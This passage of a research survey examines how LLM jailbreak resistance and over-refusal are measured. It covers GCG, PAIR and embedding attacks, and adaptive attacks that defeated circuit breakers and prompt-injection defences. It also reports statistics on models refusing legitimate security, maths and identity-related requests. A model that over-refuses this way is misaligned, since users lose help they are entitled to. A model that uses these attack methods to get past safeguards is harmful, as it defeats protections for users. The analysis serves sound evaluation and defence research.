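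Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT set has 313 requests in six categories that every major provider they checked prohibits. The requests are specific questions with checkable answers, and someone with internet access could answer any of them well within an hour. This lets a judge score how useful a reply is, as well as whether the model refused.

Many papers use only some of the requests in a set. Beyer and colleagues found tests with as few as 40 or 50 requests, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers chose them. Two papers that name HarmBench may therefore have used different requests.

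### The attack and its budget

Testers cut down the sets of requests mainly because attacks are slow. With its default settings, GCG runs for 500 rounds and tries 512 suffixes in each, so a single request takes 256,000 runs of the model. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes per request to attack a model with 7 billion parameters on one high-end graphics processor. At that speed, HarmBench's 400 text requests would take more than five days.

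Stopping an attack's search early saves time but makes the model look safer than it is. Most papers report the attack's success rate at a single stopping point, so readers cannot tell whether it was still rising. Plotting the success rate against computing effort would show this, as well as whether a retrained model resists the attack or only delays it.

A flat curve for one attack can still mislead, because a different attack may succeed. Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B to withstand GCG, and GCG then failed to reach a low loss however long it ran. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests to the same model, while PAIR, which uses no gradients, succeeded on 59.9%.

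Reusing suffixes found on another model takes even less computation. But a suffix depends on the weights used in the search, so it may fail on a different model that a new search would break. Chao and colleagues therefore treat the success rate of reused attacks as only a lower bound on the worst case. Experiments on over-refusal can have the same problem. If researchers find suffixes on the original model and try them again after retraining, the suffixes may fail just because the weights have changed, which would make the retrained model look more resistant than it is. To avoid this, researchers have to run a new search on the retrained model.

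Small implementation details also affect the measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B in several reasonable configurations, varying the chat template (the markers around each turn of a conversation), the numerical precision of the weights, and the filter that keeps unusable tokens out of the suffix. Success ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one. On Llama 2, mishandling one invisible whitespace token cut success by up to 28%. Mistakes can also inflate the rate. Widely used versions of GCG, including the one in HarmBench, often let the search pick control tokens that no user could type.

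To tell a weak search from a resistant model, Schwinn and colleagues suggest trying attacks on a problem with a known solution. A developer could train a model to reveal something harmless, such as a secret key, only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. A working input is then known to exist, so if an attack doesn't find one, the search is at fault. Testers can also check for the key without judging whether an output is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that success on such a simplified problem may be weak evidence of how an attack performs on real systems.

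### How many replies to score

Most white-box tests score one reply per request, and the model generates that reply by always choosing the most probable next token. Deployed chatbots usually choose among probable tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next.

Suppose an attacked model has a 3% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it replies. A test that scores only its most probable reply will very likely record a refusal. Someone who asks for 50 replies will get at least one harmful answer with probability

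1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured the size of this effect. They ran five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests, and saved the prompts from every step of each search so they could compare different ways of dividing a fixed amount of computing between improving the prompt and drawing more replies. GCG normally uses less than 0.01% of its computing on the one reply it scores. Drawing more replies raised measured success by up to 37 percentage points for the same total computing, and could change which models looked safer. In a one-reply test, two versions of a model might therefore seem equally resistant even though one gives harmful answers much more often.

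Scoring many replies per request can instead overstate the attack success rate. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. With one reply per request, the measured success rate is about 1%. With 100 replies per request, if one flagged reply counts as a success and the judge's errors are independent, the rate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A rate based on many replies is therefore not comparable with a rate based on one, and humans need to check the apparent successes.

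Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates before its reply is scored could also change the success rate by up to 30% when the judge looked for refusal phrases, presumably because a longer reply has more room for such a phrase. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, whereas Beyer and colleagues would let the model finish its reply, as it would for a real user.

### The judge

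A rule that only checks replies for refusal phrases can greatly inflate an attack's measured success rate, as it did for GCG on small models. Chao and colleagues compared such a rule and five model judges with human experts. They used 200 prompts and replies from attacks, on which three experts agreed about 95% of the time, and 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies counted as harmful | Harmful replies missed |
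|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase rule | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The phrase rule greatly understates models' resistance, while Llama Guard overstates it because it misses most harmful replies.

Souly and colleagues found that the phrase rule tended to rank less effective attacks above more effective ones, a worse problem than inflation. They collected human ratings for 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of attack and ranked the attacks by how well they worked. The phrase rule's ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, while the HarmBench classifier and two StrongREJECT judges had correlations between 0.82 and 0.90. Souly and colleagues explain the reversal by showing that attacks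 which get past refusal often damage the answer as well. An earlier paper had reported 43% success against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they got mostly empty or incoherent replies.

Their own judge scores each reply as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that agrees to help but rates only 0.2 for being specific and 0.4 for being convincing scores 0.3. A refusal scores 0.

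HarmBench, by contrast, counts a clear attempt to comply as a success even if, for example, the code in the reply would not run, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure safety training separately from ability. The difference matters when researchers compare a model before and after retraining. If retraining makes the model less capable, its StrongREJECT score under attack can fall even though it refuses no more often. HarmBench comes closer to measuring whether a model still refuses under attack, and StrongREJECT how much an attacker gains.

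*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) casts doubt on the accuracy of even the better judges under attack. It compared four model judges, including the HarmBench classifier, with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models, and found that on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. This understates their accuracy in everyday use, because the researchers labelled only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Still, a paper would have reported those replies as successful attacks, and human raters considered only 1,437 of them harmful, about 22%. One of the attacks tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake.

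The same study proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. With a reported rate of 40% and a precision of 50%, the corrected rate is 20%. This removes false alarms but does not add the harmful replies that the judge missed.

A judge's error rate differs between models, which distorts a before-and-after comparison more than a constant error rate would. In their critique of safety evaluations, Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on more than five million replies and found that the two disagreed by up to 24% for particular models and 25% for particular attacks. Retraining a model to refuse less often may well change how it words its replies. If the judge then makes more or fewer mistakes, the difference will look like a change in resistance. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking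 about 100 replies by hand for every new attack or defence.

### The circuit-breaker re-test

A defence from 2024 shows how several of these problems can combine. Zou, Phan and colleagues gave two open models extra training to add "circuit breakers", which disrupt a model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful text, so that the reply breaks down. They tested the models on HarmBench requests with nine attacks and judged the replies with the HarmBench classifier, checking its verdicts by hand. The table gives some of the attacks' success rates.

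| Model | No attack | GCG | PAIR | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.8% | 88.7% | 69.5% | 92.1% |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 4.9% | 11.2% | 23.3% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 44.5% | 18.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 1.2% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 9.6% |

The embedding attack results in the last column were the most surprising. This attack can feed the model any vectors, and Zou, Phan and colleagues themselves called it "unrealistically strong", but it got harmful answers to only 15.7% of requests on one defended model and 9.6% on the other.

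Two results in the table suggest that the embedding attack was underperforming. It failed on about a fifth of requests to ordinary Llama-3-8B, although an attack with this much freedom ought to control an undefended model almost completely. On the defended Mistral, PAIR did better using only text. That is odd, though not strictly a contradiction, because PAIR rewrites the whole request instead of adding to it.

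Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the test with the original code and judge but changed the attack. They replaced the optimiser, started the added vectors from a meaningful piece of text instead of filler, and scored 20 replies per request during the search. With filler, a model would open with agreement, as the attack intended, but then repeat the filler, a problem that the attack's own loss could not show.

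The first two changes raised the attack success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3. Scoring 20 replies raised both rates to 100%. Schwinn and Geisler did no further tuning.

Some of that last jump comes from a looser definition of success, since one harmful reply in 20 was now enough. The 57.2% and 51.7% figures are fairer to compare with the original results. The 100% figure measures whether an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get a harmful answer. Judge errors probably do not explain the 100% figure. In small checks by hand, Schwinn and Geisler found one false alarm among 20 replies, on a request for which other replies were actually harmful, and three harmful replies among 20 that the judge had marked safe.

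They then ran the new attack on three models without circuit breakers, Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and reached 100% on all of them.

When the attack success rate is 100% for every model, the test cannot show which models are more resistant. The result refutes the claim that circuit breakers hold up in the worst case, but it does not measure how much they help against weaker attackers. Schwinn and colleagues compare this to image recognition, where an attacker with no limits can always fool a classifier by swapping in a different picture. Success there confirms that the attack works but reveals little about the classifier. Schwinn and Geisler likewise recommend the embedding attack as a sanity check. If a model appears to resist it, the tester should suspect a flaw in the attack before believing the result.

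The embedding attack is realistic for open models, but the re-test does not show that someone typing into a closed chatbot would succeed at all. The drop in GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B, from 44.5% to 2.5%, is still valid for standard GCG. To compare models that all fail eventually, a tester would have to measure something that varies between them, such as the amount of computation per successful attack.

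### Attacks designed against the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies how a particular defence works and changes the search to defeat it. The original version of GCG is not adapted to circuit breakers or any other defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences and defeated all of them. Success rates were above 90% against most of the 12, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

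Circuit breakers were among the 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to propose increasingly effective prompts, and it broke circuit breakers on 100% of HarmBench requests. These were ordinary text prompts, so the result shows that a determined attacker can break circuit breakers without entering any vectors, a question the embedding re-test left open. The same method succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a defence that adds a carefully optimised instruction to the prompt, and a gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time.

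The study tested the other ten defences on prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in text that a model reads for its user. The evidence about refusing harmful requests is therefore narrower than a reader might assume from the headline number, but the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is just as large. A fixed set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a method that trains models to ignore injected instructions, while the adaptive attack reached 96%. The adaptive attack's lowest success rate was 71%, against a filter called PIGuard. Against MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions, the attack reached 76% without knowledge of how the defence worked and 95% with it, so some of MELON's apparent strength had come from secrecy.

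Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable, so they did not rely mainly on them and generally recommend methods that search over text directly. A tester who holds the weights should therefore run text attacks as well. The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios, the human contestants together broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

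The study did not tightly limit computing or try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A defence that fails 95% of the time after days of computing may still stop a casual attacker. The success rates also come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

Earlier in 2025, Schwinn and colleagues doubted that re-tests on this scale would happen for language models, because they required so many resources and few researchers had a reason to do them. Re-tests have continued since. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) used a version of GCG to attack JBShield, a detector that reads a model's activations. The attack had a success rate of up to 53.4% on Llama-3-8B, where the original paper had reported 0%.

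### What small numbers can show

Suppose an attack fails on all 200 requests in a test. The true success rate need not be zero, because the next 200 requests might include a few that work. One standard way to put limits on it, the Wilson interval, keeps every true rate p that lies close enough to the observed rate p̂ in n trials:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0 and n = 200, squaring both sides and dividing by p leaves p ≤ 3.84(1 − p)/200, which gives

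p ≤ 3.84 / 203.84 ≈ 1.9%

An attack that succeeds on 0 of 200 requests could still have a true success rate as high as about 1.9%, or 19 harmful answers per 1,000 attacked requests. (The Clopper-Pearson method, which Beyer and colleagues use, gives 1.8%.) Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require about 3,800 failed requests in a row. At 20 minutes per request, GCG would take more than seven weeks to run that many on one processor.

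The same formula applies to response rates. A model that answers 46 of 50 harmless requests has a measured rate of 92%, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. If a retrained version answers 49 of 50, its interval runs from about 90% to nearly 100%. The two intervals overlap, and the apparent gain of six points could easily be chance. Testing more harmless requests would reduce this uncertainty and takes little computation, because each one needs only an ordinary reply and no attack.

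When comparing a model before and after retraining, it helps to test the same requests both times and count how many outcomes change in each direction. Suppose attacks succeed on 20 of 100 requests before retraining and 25 after. If five requests changed from failure to success and none changed back, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time. If ten changed to success and five changed to failure, it would happen about 30% of the time, although the overall rise is the same.

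These calculations assume that the requests are independent, but AdvBench's two dozen bomb requests are not. They also apply only to the attack that the tester ran. For example, no confidence interval around the original 9.6% for circuit breakers would have included 100%.

### What a credible claim of resistance needs

Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should try as hard as possible to break a defence. A failure to break it is good evidence of resistance if the testers meet these conditions:

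- They run the search afresh on the exact model that the claim is about. They also run it on a model without the defence, to confirm that the attack works. An embedding attack should succeed there almost every time.
- At least one of the attacks comes from people who know how the defence works and have designed the attack to defeat it. At least one other is of a different kind from any that the developer used in training.
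- They report success at several computing budgets, and the rate has levelled off by the largest.
- They score many complete replies per request and state how many it takes to count as a success.
- People read a sample of replies from every model in the comparison, and the paper reports how often the judge was wrong on each.
- The requests are distinct, played no part in developing the defence, and are numerous enough that the confidence interval is narrower than the difference in dispute.
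- They also measure the response rate on harmless requests, with the same weights and the same system prompt.
- They release the weights and code, so that other people can try to break the model too.

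## Why safety tuning makes models refuse harmless requests

Harmful requests consist mostly of harmless parts. A request for help making a fake testimonial video, for example, may begin with "can you help me" and mention creating a video, as many harmless requests do. A training example pairs the whole request with a refusal and doesn't mark which part was the problem, so the model can learn to associate refusal with any part of it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* calls these harmless parts "refusal triggers" and argues that they are a core cause of over-refusal.

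In the study, training minimises

L = α Σ ℓ(x_h, y_r) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(x_b, y_a)

The first sum runs over the harmful requests x_h, each with a refusal y_r, and the second over the harmless requests x_b, each with an answer y_a. In plain fine-tuning, ℓ is the negative log probability the model gives the reply. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count. The harmless examples have no weight when α = 1, while each counts four times as much as a harmful one when α = 0.2.

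A low α may still not prevent over-refusal, as a much simplified, invented model shows. Suppose the model gives each phrase a score, adds up the scores and refuses if the total is above 1. It trains on one harmful request, about breaking into a filing cabinet in an office. Nothing in the example shows which phrase matters, so training raises the scores for "break into", "filing cabinet" and "office" equally, to 0.6 each. The request now totals 1.8 and the model refuses it, as intended. But a question about organising an office filing cabinet totals 1.2, so the model refuses that too. Training on a thousand harmless examples about cooking would leave these scores unchanged, but a few about office filing cabinets would lower the scores for "filing cabinet" and "office".

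### Testing the triggers

To test this on real models, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. They accepted the new request only if GPT-4o answered it. One training request was about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The sanitised version is about how to get into the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely.

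GPT-4o then rewrote the sanitised requests in three ways, each further from the training text. The closest rewrite changed only the wording. The next could drop one element, which in the filing cabinet request was the word "legally". The loosest could drop anything, and the same request became a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The table shows the share of these harmless requests that a version of Llama-3-8B refused after plain fine-tuning. This version had already been retrained to remove its refusals, so it refused very few requests before the fine-tuning.

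| Harmless request | Before fine-tuning | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitised training request | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Loose rewrite | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The α = 1 results are weak evidence for triggers, since a model trained with no harmless examples might refuse almost anything. In the more informative α = 0.2 results, refusals fall by 26 percentage points as the requests move away from the training text. New wording alone makes almost no difference, so the model seems to have learned the content of the training requests more than their exact words. Llama 2, which the researchers trained on refusals that begin with a few words of agreement, shows the same pattern. Its refusals at α = 0.2 fall from 66.9% to 31.7%.

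The researchers also looked for triggers in activation space. They compared Llama 2's activations on ordinary user requests, from a set called Koala, with its activations on the sanitised training requests. They measured cosine similarity at the last token and averaged it over the later layers. The requests that the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the requests it answered were to theirs. This is only a correlation. A request that resembles a sanitised training request usually resembles the harmful original too, and the measurement can't show which resemblance is linked to the refusal.

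Triggers don't explain all the over-refusal in the study. After training with about 22,000 generic harmless examples, the same version of Llama-3-8B refused 95.8% of a set of school maths problems, which share almost nothing with the harmful requests. That looks like a model that refuses nearly everything. A reinforcement learning version fits the trigger account much better, since it refused none of the maths problems but 98.5% of a set of alarming-looking harmless prompts. (The study counts refusals by looking for stock phrases, so all these numbers are somewhat rough.)

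Names of social groups would be likely triggers, because they appear in many hateful requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a collection of statements about such groups, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. When a prompt consisted of someone saying they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B declined to respond in case the reply seemed discriminatory. Al Hasan and Biswas didn't examine the training data, so the link to triggers is a guess, but it's hard to see what else in that message could have caused the refusal.

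### Refusals met by security defenders

People who defend computer systems have to use the vocabulary of attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests to language models from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were for legitimate defence. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall: Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. These figures count vague replies without usable detail as refusals, so the share of outright refusals was lower.

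The models refused most often in some of the most urgent work. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing weaknesses before anyone exploits them) and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues describe these two groups of requests as semantically equivalent, but the students didn't write matched pairs, so some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks.

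Individual words are a poor guide to which requests a model will refuse. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict refusals and scored them by how often they ranked a refused request above an answered one, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier given only whether the request contained attack terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57, while one given an embedding of the whole prompt scored 0.83. Refused requests also tended to lie near other refused requests in the embedding space. This agrees with the trigger study, in which changing the wording but not the content made little difference.

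The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said that they were on the defending team or that the competition was authorised, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a statement. When the researchers reworded the same requests to remove the statement, the rate dropped to 13.7%, which is good evidence that the statement itself caused much of the difference. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them falsely. The study's most striking number, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack terms and a claim of authorisation, deserves less weight because the other percentages imply that only about ten requests had both.

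A person who meets a refusal can reword the request or switch to another model, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. Campbell and colleagues are more worried about automated defenders, which may fail partway through a job without anyone noticing. An attacker can avoid refusals by choosing a model without safety training.

### Test sets and who decides what is harmless

The competition requests were harmless because of who sent them and why. A test set has no such context, so someone must decide from the text alone which requests a good model would answer.

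Researchers wrote XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, in ten categories, and 200 unsafe lookalikes by hand. They relied on their own judgement to decide what was harmless, and most of the prompts are easy for a human reader to classify. Writing by hand limits the size of a test set, so later developers used language models to generate prompts that look harmful but aren't. PHTest has about 3,200 of these and OR-Bench has 80,000, including about 1,300 that are difficult for strong models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FalseReject* that both lack quality control. PHTest does allow for some doubt by labelling controversial prompts separately from harmless ones.

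Zhang and colleagues built the FalseReject dataset by having one language model write harmless prompts that look dangerous and another judge whether they really are. The first model uses each verdict to make its next prompt more alarming. A prompt is kept only if at least one of four other models refuses it and a final model confirms that it is harmless. People then chose about 1,100 prompts for the test set that seemed sensitive but that a model could answer safely given enough context. This standard is looser than XSTest's. Many of the prompts have both an innocent and a dangerous reading, so it isn't always obvious that a refusal is a mistake.

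For *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), experienced red-teamers, who attack models to test them, wrote 500 harmful prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and paired each with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For example, a request about making a chemical weapon is paired with a request for a lab protocol for aspirin. The harmless prompts often lack the alarming wording as well as the harmful purpose, which may be why models seldom refuse them. On average, 26 models from 2024 and 2025 refused 4.3% of the harmless prompts, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 21.8%.

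Automatic classifiers can also decide which prompts count as harmless. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built about 10,000 prompts by paraphrasing existing ones and kept only those to which moderation classifiers gave a middling risk score. "Harmless" there means something closer to "not clearly harmful". Their main finding is that a model may answer one wording of a request and refuse a close paraphrase, so any measured refusal rate depends partly on the wording the test uses.

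### The same models on different test sets

Zhang and colleagues ran eight models from 2024 on several test sets and judged all the replies by the same method. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each of four models refused, and the average for all eight.

| Model | XSTest | PHTest | OR-Bench | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17.6 | 39.8 | 23.1 | 84.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.2 | 25.6 | 8.5 | 58.1 |
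| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.6 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 31.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 18.3 |
| Average of all eight | 12.1 | 14.0 | 6.2 | 40.7 |

The same eight models have an average response rate of 88% on XSTest and 59% on FalseReject, so a response rate means very little unless the test set is named. Some of the difference is by design, because FalseReject contains only prompts that at least one model had already refused.

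Which models over-refuse most also depends on the test set. Of the eight models, Llama-3.3-70B refused the second-largest share of XSTest and the smallest share of PHTest, so a developer could truthfully present it as one of the worst for over-refusal or as the best.

Rates from different papers are even harder to compare. Seven of the eight models refused a smaller share of OR-Bench than of XSTest. Al Hasan and Biswas got the opposite result for Llama-3-8B, which refused 11.1% of OR-Bench and 4.2% of XSTest. They used a different judge, and their model was slightly older than any of the Llama models in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Either difference could explain the result. An experiment on whether answering more requests weakens resistance should therefore measure the response rate on more than one test set.

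### Partial answers

Many replies are neither a full answer nor a refusal. Given a question with an innocent reading and a dangerous one, a model may answer the innocent one, explain its concern about the other and leave out anything risky. Zhang and colleagues call this safe partial compliance. They count it as a success on both kinds of prompt, in what they call the useful safety rate:

for harmless prompts: (full answers + safe partial answers) / all harmless prompts

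for harmful prompts: (refusals + safe partial answers) / all harmful prompts

Counting partial answers as well as full ones has a large effect on FalseReject results. Llama-3.1-405B fully answered 56.3% of the prompts, but its useful safety rate, which includes partial answers, was 74.6%. Mistral-7B and the tiny Llama-3.2-1B have similar rates of full answers, at 82.1% and 78.4%, but with partial answers included, Mistral-7B reaches 99.5% and Llama-3.2-1B only 86.6%. Microsoft's Phi-4 models gain 30 to 40 percentage points, while GPT-4o, which tends either to answer fully or to refuse, gains less than 15.

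The 41% average refusal rate on FalseReject evidently includes partial answers. Llama-3.1-405B's refusal rate in that comparison is 42.5%, close to the share of its replies that gave less than a full answer. It refused outright in only about 25% of its replies.

Under the useful safety rate, a model that gave a cautious half-answer to every request, harmless or harmful, would score 100% on both formulas, although its users might find it close to useless. Giving some credit for partial answers still seems reasonable, but how much they are worth depends on what the person needed. General advice does little for a student with an intruder in the system, which is presumably why Campbell and colleagues counted such replies as refusals.

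The choice of what to count as a refusal still matters for recent models. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 141 questions about protein design to 19 models in May 2026. Each set of three questions poses the same task for one harmless human protein and two riskier targets, classified by fixed rules based on biological databases. The models refused or gave no usable reply 31.5% of the time, or 47.3% if partial answers also count as failures. Both figures include the riskier questions, some of which a model may have good reason to refuse. But partial answers and evasions were, if anything, more common on the harmless questions, where they added 18 percentage points to the failure rate.

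### Current rates

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) reports refusal rates for six commercial models in August 2026. Each model replied once to each prompt. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one, and partial answers had a separate label. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

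| Test set | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PHTest, harmless | 1.5 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| PHTest, controversial | 3.0 | 20.1 | 4.4 | 10.2 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 6.2 | 32.8 | 9.9 | 25.9 | 19.3 | 7.0 |
| FalseReject | 15.7 | 45.2 | 26.3 | 36.7 | 27.1 | 15.2 |

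These models have almost no room left to improve on XSTest. A rate of 0.4% is one prompt out of 250, and AIMS's *XSTest*, a catalogue entry from a Stanford group, lists the test as saturated. An experiment that tried to make a current commercial model answer more requests could hardly show a gain on it. The models can still improve on FalseReject and the hard part of OR-Bench, where their scores also still differ from one another. Refusal rates also depend heavily on which prompts count as harmless. On PHTest, all six models refused controversial prompts at least twice as often as harmless ones.

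Over-refusal has probably fallen since 2024, but it is unclear by how much. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 84.3% of FalseReject prompts in the earlier comparison, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 45.2% in this one. The earlier figure appears to count partial answers as refusals and the later one doesn't, so some of the drop comes from the change in counting.

Repeating a prompt seldom changed the result. Jordan sent each refused prompt outside the harmful sets four more times, and between 2% and 15% of them, depending on the model, got a mix of refusals and other replies. That range changes with how one counts replies on which the judges disagreed, but the choice of judge matters more. Across all prompts, including harmful ones, searching for refusal phrases would have raised GPT-5 mini's measured refusal rate from 20.9% to 32.8%, because it often opens with such a phrase and then answers. It would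 have lowered Opus 5's from 11.5% to 7.0%, because Opus 5 words its refusals more conversationally.

The table counts only refusals that the models wrote themselves. Anthropic also runs a separate filter that can stop a request to Opus 5 before or during the reply, and it blocked 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Counting both refusals and blocks, a user would have received no answer to 23.6% of them, almost four times the rate in the table. The other five models had few such blocks or none. Retraining a model to refuse less would not change what a separate filter blocks, and someone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. The rates in the table are therefore the relevant ones for white-box attacks, although they understate how often Opus 5 users get no answer.

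## Why a higher response rate could weaken resistance, and when it need not

In some models, removing the direction linked to over-refusal also stops many correct refusals. Retraining a model to answer more harmless requests might therefore weaken the mechanism that an attacker has to defeat. A hypothetical example with invented round numbers shows how much resistance a model could lose this way, and when it would lose none.

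### A single threshold

Suppose a model gives every request a danger score and refuses when the score is above a threshold t. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of harmful requests have mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The two groups overlap because some harmless requests look alarming and some harmful ones look innocent. An attacker can lower the score of any harmful request by an amount s. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, then

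over-refusal rate = 1 − Φ(t)

attack success rate = Φ(t − 3 + s)

When s = 0, the second formula gives the share of harmful requests that the model answers without an attack. Now suppose that s = 2 and the developer raises the threshold from 1 to 1.5 so that the model refuses less.

| | Threshold 1 | Threshold 1.5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 15.9% | 6.7% | −9.2 |
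| Harmful requests answered, no attack | 2.3% | 6.7% | +4.4 |
| Harmful requests answered under attack | 50.0% | 69.1% | +19.1 |

Each percentage point gained in response rate lowers the refusal rate by about half a point on plain harmful requests, but by about two points under attack. Few plain harmful requests score near the threshold, so moving it affects few of them. The attack lowers the scores of harmful requests until the centre of their distribution is at the original threshold. Scores are most concentrated there, so moving the threshold affects many more requests. A developer who tested only plain harmful requests would measure less than a quarter of the drop that occurs under attack.

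The measured damage also depends on how strong the attack is:

| Attacker's shift s | Attack success, threshold 1 | Attack success, threshold 1.5 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 93.3% | 9.2 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 |

A tester can't see lost resistance with a very weak attack or a very strong one, such as an embedding attack that succeeds on every request (bottom of the table). To find the loss, the tester needs an attack that succeeds on roughly half the requests, or results at several computing budgets.

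In this model, each further point of response rate also adds more attack success as over-refusal falls. With s = 2, the increase is e^(t − 0.5) points, which is 1.6 at a threshold of 1, 2.7 at 1.5 and 4.5 at 2.

### Better separation and weaker attacks

Raising the threshold t is only one way to refuse fewer harmless requests. If μ is the mean score of harmful requests, the attack success rate is Φ(t − μ + s). A developer can therefore raise t by 0.5 without weakening resistance if training also raises μ by 0.5 or lowers s by 0.5. Training can also lower the scores of harmless requests while the threshold stays fixed. The table compares some combinations.

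| Change to the model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answered, no attack | Harmful answered under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| Threshold up to 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 69.1% |
| Harmless mean down to −0.5 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| Threshold up to 1.5, attacker's shift down to 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Threshold up to 1.5, harmful mean up to 4, attacker's shift up to 3.5 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 84.1% |

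Lowering the scores of harmless requests removes more than half of the over-refusal without weakening resistance. Training on harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful training set, as in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, should lower these scores. Giving refusals less weight in training, or rewarding the model for answering in general, would mostly move the threshold instead.

Developers can reduce the attacker's shift by training the model on attacked requests or, as Coalson and Hong did, by training it to keep refusing after one direction is removed. In the fourth row, the smaller shift more than offsets the higher threshold under attack, though the model still answers more harmful requests than before when it isn't attacked.

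The last row shows the risk that a model learns to tell harmless requests from harmful ones by a superficial sign of innocence that harmful requests normally lack. Plain tests would then show fewer errors of both kinds. But an attacker could add the same sign to a harmful request, so the shift an attack can cause would grow by more than the separation between the groups, and attacks would succeed 84% of the time.

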